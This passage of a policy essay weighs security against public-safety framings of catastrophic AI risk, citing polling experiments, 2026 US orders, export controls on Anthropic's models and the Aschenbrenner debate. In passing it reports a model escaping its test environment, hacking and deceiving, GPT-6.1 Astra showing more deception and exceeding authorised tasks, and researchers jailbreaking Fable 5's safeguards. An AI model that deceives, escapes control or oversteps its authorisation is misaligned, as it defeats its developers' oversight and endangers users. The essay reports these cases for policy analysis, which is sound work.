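In *Framing and Source Credibility in American Political Discourse About Climate Change* (Calderwood, 2021), 601 people read a security or health message from a Democratic or Republican governor. The security messages again convinced readers that cutting emissions would help national security, regardless of the governor's or reader's party. But readers trusted the Republican governor less, and overall support rose only with a Democratic governor, by a third of a point on a seven-point scale. About 42% of participants failed attention checks, so the experiment could easily have missed real differences between the parties.

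The climate experiments show fairly consistently that a security message makes people think of an issue as a security matter, but not that it reliably wins more support for action than a health message.

### Extinction, children, jobs and China

Researchers have also tested messages about AI, but no published experiment seems to compare a national security warning directly with a health or consumer safety warning.

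GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early American experiment on arguments about military AI. All participants read that analysts thought an arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an official's argument for investing heavily to stay ahead. Others read a warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, accompanied by a quotation from Elon Musk. A third group read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk version clearly changed opinions, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The Hawking version was closer to a survival-of-humanity framing, but its lack of a clear effect is weak evidence about that framing because the speakers also differed. The argument for staying ahead may have had no effect because everyone had just read about the race.

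In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present problems. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether such warnings divert funding or regulators' attention.

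Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closest to comparing security messages with others in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Inequality, mental health and extinction did worse, with extinction last. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

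Security messages did better than mental health messages, but the mental health average was lowered by one unpopular sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that sentence, people picked the mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. People also had to choose between messages, so the results show which ones they preferred, not whether any of them changed people's minds.

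In a British experiment in March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the scores for willingness to act as 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. These scores are positions on an index, not percentages of readers who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

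The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who opposes such campaigns, discusses what appears to be the same study in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says that AI-enabled warfare also resonated better than extinction. If so, a danger that sounds military can move people more than one that threatens everybody, but this would not show that a national security framing worked, because people may object to AI in warfare on humanitarian grounds.

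Extinction messages may do so badly partly because they lack concrete events. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that reacted to scripts about AI risk in July and August 2026. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The August script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The groups were small and not randomly assigned, and the script had changed in other ways too. Still, participants in July had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

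### What voters put first

Polls can show which AI risks people worry about, though the ranking depends on the question. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But when people had to name important problems without prompting, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

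Voters seem to think they can have both security and safety. In May 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reported that 88% of American voters wanted AI systems tested for national security and 87% for the well-being of children and families. Respondents could say yes to both, and a one-point gap is too small to be meaningful in a poll of 1,000 people. AIPI, an advocacy group, found in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that likely voters preferred mandatory "safety and security standards" to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. Because the question combined safety and security, the results cannot show which of the two attracted people.

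Competition with China divides voters more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broader support for leadership. However, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that when voters had to choose, they preferred stricter rules to keeping the lead. These results are compatible because people can value leadership but value safety more. The argument about China can also weaken support for restraint. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

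### From survey answers to laws

Nearly all of these experiments measured reactions within minutes of a single message, so they cannot show whether an effect lasts a month or survives a campaign by opponents. McCright and colleagues included one short counterargument, and even that weakened the security message. Signing a petition is better evidence of support than stating an opinion, but it takes only a few seconds.

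People may also change their minds once they learn about a policy's drawbacks. The Change Research question included one possible drawback, the loss of the American lead in AI. Voters' reactions to more expensive services, lost jobs or a fall in the value of their pensions are much harder to predict, because these would happen gradually and companies would draw attention to them.

Legislators may respond differently from the public, and only one of these experiments included them. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes emails sent to about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. Some emails stressed the economy and competition with China, and others stressed social and ethical problems, such as a man's wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. Emails that told a story raised engagement by 30% compared with emails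 that gave basic information about the organization that sent them. The social stories did as well as the geopolitical ones among legislators of both parties.

Engagement there meant clicking a link or signing up for an online seminar, which commits a politician to very little. Security arguments may carry more weight in Washington, where legislators decide on defence budgets and export controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the policy researcher Samm Sacks on what she calls an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

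## Which limits on AI have come from security arguments so far?

Security arguments get attention in Washington, but attention alone does not limit AI. Leaving aside the unfinished talks on autonomous weapons, democracies have limited AI through a handful of orders, laws, lawsuits and company decisions. Most are less than two years old, so they are better evidence of how quickly each kind of argument produces a limit than of how long the limit will last.

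### Officials' language before 2026

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how influential Americans describe AI. They collected 25 texts by government bodies, technical experts and news media, tagged passages with 30 codes such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. The texts they name date from 2019 to 2024.

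The government texts contained two kinds of security language, which roughly match Hobson and Corry's distinction between threats and risks. Threat language is used to identify a hostile actor and argue for exceptional measures, while risk language is used to argue for safety margins and rules. In a 2019 report by a national security commission on AI, 10.67% of the tags were for militarization and 3.34% for regulation. In President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the institutions, since a commission on national security would be expected to write about rivals and weapons. Threat language was also more common in documents from Trump's first term, but the researchers considered that pattern inconclusive.

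In most of the texts, experts named humanity as the thing to protect. In a one-sentence statement in 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. One exception was a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, presented the United States as the defender of the free world against China. Experts and security officials could therefore agree that AI was dangerous but disagree about whom it threatened.

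These counts show how people wrote, not whom they persuaded, and they can mislead about the measures themselves. Biden's order, for example, was written in the language of regulation but relied on a security law. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells remark that its duty to report on the training and testing of the largest models would be standard practice in aviation or pharmaceuticals. Biden imposed that duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

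Britain adopted the language of security without limiting AI. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute tests models but cannot block them. It still works with companies on the most serious risks. In 2026 it helped look for weaknesses in a new model's safeguards, according to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

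### An order with a secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and kept it from wide release. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had argued for weeks about how strict and how mandatory the order's testing programme should be.

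Trump's stated aims were to protect American computer systems, stop adversaries from stealing American technology, and develop the country's own AI capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as presenting AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Both descriptions are about the nation, and the order also includes the phrase "global AI dominance".

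The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the programme. Agencies would develop classified tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release.

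Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that he cited none. The tests also would not cover a model that could help someone make a virus, or one that escaped its developer's control, unless it was also good at hacking.

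Officials finished the framework around the end of July but did not publish it. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The administration made an agreement with the group in September but still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The records included a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

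Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal website Lawfare, that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether developers may share models with other governments. One known gap is that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models.

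The order is clearly a security measure by the three markers. The argument for it was about national security, the NSA makes the most important decision, and the tests are classified. But the order did not itself keep any model from the public.

### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

Ten days later the government did force a withdrawal. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. The ban took effect at once and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

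The government did not announce its reasons, but Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" would get the models, Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that this reason fits the order poorly. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries but applied it to people from everywhere else too, and he did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives the underlying software.

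The terms of the ban are the best evidence of its aim. They restricted access by citizenship, so an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 but a British hospital could not. A government that mainly wanted to protect everyone from a dangerous model would hardly have written the ban that way. The stated purpose was to deny the models to rivals. Americans lost access only because Anthropic had no practical way to separate them from foreigners.

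The event that prompted the letter was less specific to rivals, because it involved abilities that could help any hacker. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a separate letter supporting its position. The government has not published an analysis that answers them.

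Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Members of Congress had already asked, in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether the Commerce Department had skipped required consultation and public notice.

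Some observers suspected that the government issued the order to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* records this speculation and calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also says it was hard to tell whether safety was the motive. The dispute may have made officials more willing to act, but less than two weeks later they asked OpenAI to restrict a model of similar ability, which suggests that retaliation was not the whole explanation.

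Lutnick allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Both times he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. By then it had promised the government earlier access to future models. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but blocked harmless requests more often.

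The filter was aimed at rivals but applied to all users, so it had a benefit for everyone. The benefit was small because the filter mainly blocked one technique for getting information that other models already provided. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had anticipated such side effects, giving the example of a government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft and so also keeps terrorists from getting the models.

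### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House office that advises the president on science and technology asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure that safeguards were adequate.

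OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June and said it was acting at the government's request. Testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then examined the model. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, so the limit lasted 13 days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the discussions with officials as a "collaborative back and forth".

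A wish to keep the model from rivals explains this delay less well than it explains the letter to Anthropic, because almost all Americans had to wait too. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* repeats a report that officials wanted intelligence agencies to find potential threats before "malicious actors and rogue foreign governments" could use the model. This is still a national security argument, but it includes protection against ordinary criminals and could benefit people in other countries.

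It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given the company a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI had been working with the government on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, which suggests it would have cooperated to some extent anyway. But it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

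Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the government had in effect created a licensing system. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as involuntary approval before release. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner, made the same argument. The critics are right that a company would take a large risk by ignoring a government request. But a licence normally has published conditions and a way to appeal, and neither OpenAI's customers nor its competitors could find out what OpenAI had to do to get permission.

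### Laws that define a catastrophe

Legislatures have mostly treated AI as a matter of public or product safety. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those companies since August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it did not propose delaying the duties on the most capable models.

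The Act calls the largest dangers "systemic risk", meaning harm that can spread widely from the most capable models and seriously affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This covers more than catastrophes, because a violation of rights can qualify even if nobody dies. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

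A code of practice explains how companies can comply. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list its four main risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over AI
- sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour

Companies that sign the code must describe levels of capability that would make a model more dangerous, including at least one that no current model has reached, and plan their precautions in advance. They have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

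California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

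New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires companies to publish plans for catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of control. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

These laws address catastrophe more directly than the federal security measures did, since both cover biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking. But neither lets state officials keep a dangerous model off the market. An earlier California bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 instead legally requires what leading companies were already doing voluntarily, so it demands limited change from them.

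The federal government has opposed even these modest laws. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI rules and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones (Jenner & Block, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Zhang and colleagues note that he generally cannot override state laws without an act of Congress.

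### Privacy, children and consumer law

A privacy regulator was the first to get a major chatbot withdrawn from an entire country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. In its published order, the authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Catastrophic risk was not a reason for the order, but the case shows that an ordinary regulator can act within days.

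Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions and had either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. The suits allege harm to users that has already happened, so they are not precautionary, and they do not concern catastrophe.

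On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's ban on unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They are making an argument about human survival through ordinary politics, using a court and consumer law.

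Neither set of suits has yet limited anything. A suit can matter before a final ruling. In the ozone case, a court deadline for the EPA gave Reagan's officials a reason to prefer a treaty. But that deadline came from a law that already required the EPA to act on ozone, and the nonprofits have no comparable law about advanced AI.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also limited their own models. Anthropic kept Mythos from wide release for about two months in 2026, longer than either delay the government caused that June. It made a security argument of a kind, citing the model's hacking ability, but no official had ordered it to wait.

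OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, concerned something closer to the danger that worries many AI researchers most. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developers intend. It had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

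OpenAI described this as a safety decision, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that security officials requested it. Outside pressure may still have contributed, since the company was facing lawsuits and California law required it to follow its own published safety plan. Waiting was also easier because the company had a replacement ready within weeks.

### Speed, secrecy and legal power

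| Limit | Main framing | How soon | How long | How open | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on early access, 2026 | National security | About two months after the Mythos announcement | In force | Order public, framework secret | Cyberattacks only |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | Three days after release | 19 days | Secret letter, later leaked | Hacking and foreign military use |
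| First release of GPT-5.6 | National security | Before release | 13 days | Limit public, criteria secret | Mainly cyberattacks |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Product and public safety | Four years after the Act's proposal | In force | Public | Yes, including loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | Public safety | About a year after the earlier veto | In force | Public | Yes, including loss of control |
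| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy and child protection | Four months after release | Four weeks | Public | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company safety standards | Before release | Replaced within weeks | Partly public | Related to loss of control |

The US government has kept a finished model from the public only in response to security arguments, and it then acted within days. This may be because security moves officials faster than public safety does. Italy's order suggests another explanation. Both the Commerce Department and the Italian regulator already had legal powers to act against a company without waiting for a legislature, though the department may have stretched its own. California's officials have no such power over a model that fails its developer's tests.

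Trump had also rejected licensing and tried to override state laws, so officials worried about a particular model had few options besides export controls and private requests. The speed of the June measures therefore does not show that a safety regulator with clear power to stop a release would have been slower.

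## Must catastrophic AI risk be treated as a security issue for democracies to act early?

The American orders of June 2026 came quickly partly because officials already had security powers and had few others to use. Some people expect this to remain true, and conclude that anyone who wants early limits on AI must first persuade the national security establishment. Their case has three premises:

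1. Advanced AI has great military value.
2. Democracies do not give up militarily valuable technology on health grounds.
3. Only security institutions have the authority and the intelligence to act in time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build it. He thought a lead of a few months might decide a war, and that the entire American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He argued that private companies could not stop Chinese spies from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no chief executive should command such a weapon alone. He wrote that regulation might work if AI developed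 slowly, but not in a year when the situation changed every week. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

The clearest defence of the second premise is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Wang, the founder of an AI data company. They considered a plan for all countries to stop development voluntarily once a model showed a dangerous ability such as hacking, but called it implausible because armed forces want those abilities. A treaty would not help if nobody could verify it, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

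Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that a security framing would lead to restraint. That conclusion needs a fourth premise, that security institutions would choose to limit AI once they were in charge. Aschenbrenner's proposed project would build superintelligence under guard and as fast as possible. Governments can also act early to build a dangerous technology rather than limit it, as happened with the atomic bomb.

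### Testing the premises

Some AI abilities have military value. The US government restricted Anthropic's models because they could help hackers and foreign armies, and Hendrycks and his co-authors describe future systems that might locate nuclear submarines or suddenly disable a country's infrastructure. Khlaaf and West (2025) were more sceptical in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, pointing to AI's poor military record and arguing that it is a tool for automation and decision support rather than a weapon. The hacking abilities of the 2026 models make that position harder to defend. But Khlaaf and West also warned that an unreliable model inside a weapon gives the enemy something to exploit, which is still a good reason for generals to want limits.

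In earlier cases, governments gave up the part of a technology that their armed forces could do without and kept the rest. Nixon, for example, renounced biological weapons but not nerve gas. AI is harder to divide this way. Armed forces don't want an AI that deceives its operators or escapes their control, but the same training run that produces the hacking ability they do want may also produce deception.

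The second premise fits the history best. Health arguments have never restrained a weapon that generals considered essential, and the humanitarian campaign that overcame opposition from Britain's Defence Ministry to restrictions on cluster munitions came after decades of injuries. But security arguments have seldom restrained such weapons either. The Baruch Plan failed, and the 1963 test ban let the superpowers keep developing warheads. The best example of success is the 1972 limit on missile defences, which worked because each superpower expected to be safer under it. The premise is therefore a reason to expect that AI will be hard to restrain under any framing.

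The third premise is partly about speed, and Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb counts against it. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939. An official committee then gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research, and later ignored a British report for months. The full effort began only in December 1941. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that officials had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner expects a similarly late and crude response to AI after frightening demonstrations, like the American reaction to Covid-19 in March 2020, and that would be an emergency response rather than a precaution.

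It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project. The export controls of June 2026 were a step in that direction, but they limited who could use two finished models and left development to private companies.

The premise is stronger for intelligence. A civilian regulator can't find out that a foreign spy service has stolen a model or that a rival is hiding a data centre. Regulators also know too little about companies in their own countries, and most depend on what developers choose to tell them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, notes that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, less than a leading company spends in a week. But legislatures can fix this domestic problem with money and legal powers, as they did for other regulators,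 so it doesn't show that military or intelligence agencies should do the job.

### Is China the threat, or the technology?

Aschenbrenner called his position "AGI realism" in *V. Parting Thoughts*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The three tenets of AGI realism are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that only a healthy lead would give democracies a margin for error, and that only American leadership could realistically stop superintelligence from spreading to dangerous states.

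Critics replied that Aschenbrenner had made China the main threat, although he admitted that people might fail to control the technology itself. Seeing China that way favours racing and makes a pause look like surrender, even though the two countries share an interest in not building something that neither could control. Several critics relied on Sears's finding that governments fail to protect humanity when they worry more about one another. They also complained that Aschenbrenner dismissed an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way" with little argument. By his own estimate, the necessary computers would cost about a trillion dollars, which very few countries could afford, so very few would have to agree to stop.

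Aschenbrenner presented his main claim as a forecast of what would happen whether or not people liked it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that AI will be essential to military competition but disputes that a government takeover follows. Other critics objected that such a forecast helps bring about what it describes, because officials who believe a race has begun will start racing. This objection is close to Wæver's idea that calling something a security issue is itself an action.

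His defenders had a better answer on safety. They argued that a country well ahead of its rivals, unlike one only just ahead, could delay a training run for a few months if tests looked worrying. This works only if officials know they are ahead and are willing to use the time. The Manhattan Project carried on after the Allies learned in late 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" when the United States was ahead.

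Another reply was that security officials might be the only advocates of caution a Trump government would listen to. Several people in the debate thought this in the summer of 2024, when Donald Trump seemed likely to return to office and some of his allies saw AI safety as a left-wing cause. Events have partly supported them, since the federal government later opposed state safety laws but restricted models on security grounds. However, other arguments have also moved Republicans, including Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI over harm to users.

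Not all security officials want to race, either. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, distinguished two races. One is the contest with China for economic and military power. The other is the race to build superintelligence, which he described as humanity against its own creations. He warned that "conflating these races invites catastrophe". He wanted the United States to win the first and negotiate a treaty with China about the second, which he said "cannot be won with China—only survived".

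Beall shows that a security framing can support restraint, but his programme also included tighter export controls, much faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and perhaps nationalization. A government could easily take up those parts and neglect the treaty, because defence officials already wanted some of them and none of them required China's consent. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs similarly demanded more underground tests in return for supporting the test ban.

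### How much risk would a race justify?

People who see AI mainly as a contest may accept dangers they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with a story about the first atomic test, when some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, which is more than 30,000 times lower than 10%.

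Yet these writers want governments to see AI through a national security lens. A commission that advises Congress on China has recommended an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The writers oppose this because satellites could easily spot the site and China would respond before the project was finished. They argue that rivals will deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one country permanent dominance. The sabotage could range from hacking to missile strikes on data centres, though Beall called talk of bombing them irresponsible. These threats might restrain everyone, but only if each government could recognize a dangerous project in time and attack it without starting a war.

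Khlaaf and West make the opposing case from the history of safety engineering. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer, helped found formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. He suggested that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and let elected officials and the public decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and some safety organizations of taking over that decision, and of using an arms race and "speculative" existential risks to justify lower standards.

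Their criticism of who decides does not depend on their view of existential risk. Starr's limit would be very demanding if the risk were real. A technology with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would already reach his maximum of 100 expected deaths per million people a year. The arms race with the Soviet Union did not stop Americans from discussing such limits for power stations, although the process had faults. One was that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety until the mid-1970s, when Congress gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

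### Splitting the work between spies and regulators

That division suggests a middle position, in which governments use security tools for theft, misuse and rivals, and ordinary law for testing, liability and release. Counterintelligence officers would help companies vet staff and protect model weights. Export officials would track advanced chips, much as they already track ingredients for chemical weapons. Specialists with security clearances would test whether a model could help someone make a virus, because publishing the details could help an attacker. A civilian regulator would set the standards for testing and decide whether a company could release a model, and courts would make companies pay for harm.

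Some people who favour a security framing have proposed parts of this. Hendrycks and his co-authors want chip tracking and protected weights, but also legal rules for AI agents. Beall wants classified tests for weapons and loss of control. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it deals with a military danger partly by inspecting ordinary factories.

A regulator would sometimes have to act on evidence it could not publish, such as a secret test showing that a model could help make a weapon. A law could let the regulator announce its decision and a general reason, while a judge examined the secret evidence in private. Without such a law, security officials would make the decision by themselves, as they did in June 2026.

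Another risk is that the security part will grow, because officials who believe that superintelligence is imminent could justify almost any use of security powers. That belief may be wrong. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Time limits on these powers would reduce the damage from a mistaken forecast. For example, an emergency order could expire after six months unless the legislature renewed it.

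### If a crisis comes first

Wilkinson and her co-authors doubt that governments will agree on strong international rules before something goes badly wrong. They expect a crisis to make action easier for a short time, and think its framing will influence whether officials treat it as an isolated failure or as a danger that calls for an exceptional response. They cite Britain's response to Covid-19, where treating the disease as a security threat gave the government resources it could not otherwise have used.

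But the same pandemic is their main example of failed cooperation between countries. Governments argued about where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues think the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 went better partly because banks were failing in all the major economies at once and central banks already had the staff and powers to respond. They therefore recommend presenting an AI crisis as a collective international threat. They also want governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect under conditions agreed in advance and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny.

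How a crisis begins could make their advice hard to follow. If an American model escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals in several countries, officials could plausibly describe the danger as one that all countries share. If Chinese hackers used a stolen model to cause the same damage, officials could hardly avoid framing it as a national security issue, and that framing would probably lead to retaliation and tighter secrecy rather than joint limits.

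Three case studies cannot establish that major restraint needs a crisis, and the American ban on CFC sprays came before anyone had observed ozone loss. The case studies do support preparing early. Wilkinson and her co-authors point out that a draft amendment on HFCs, which replaced many CFCs, existed for years before governments adopted it in 2016. A regulator or campaign group could write a similar draft for AI now, without deciding whether to call the danger a security issue.

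### Is AI like CFCs?

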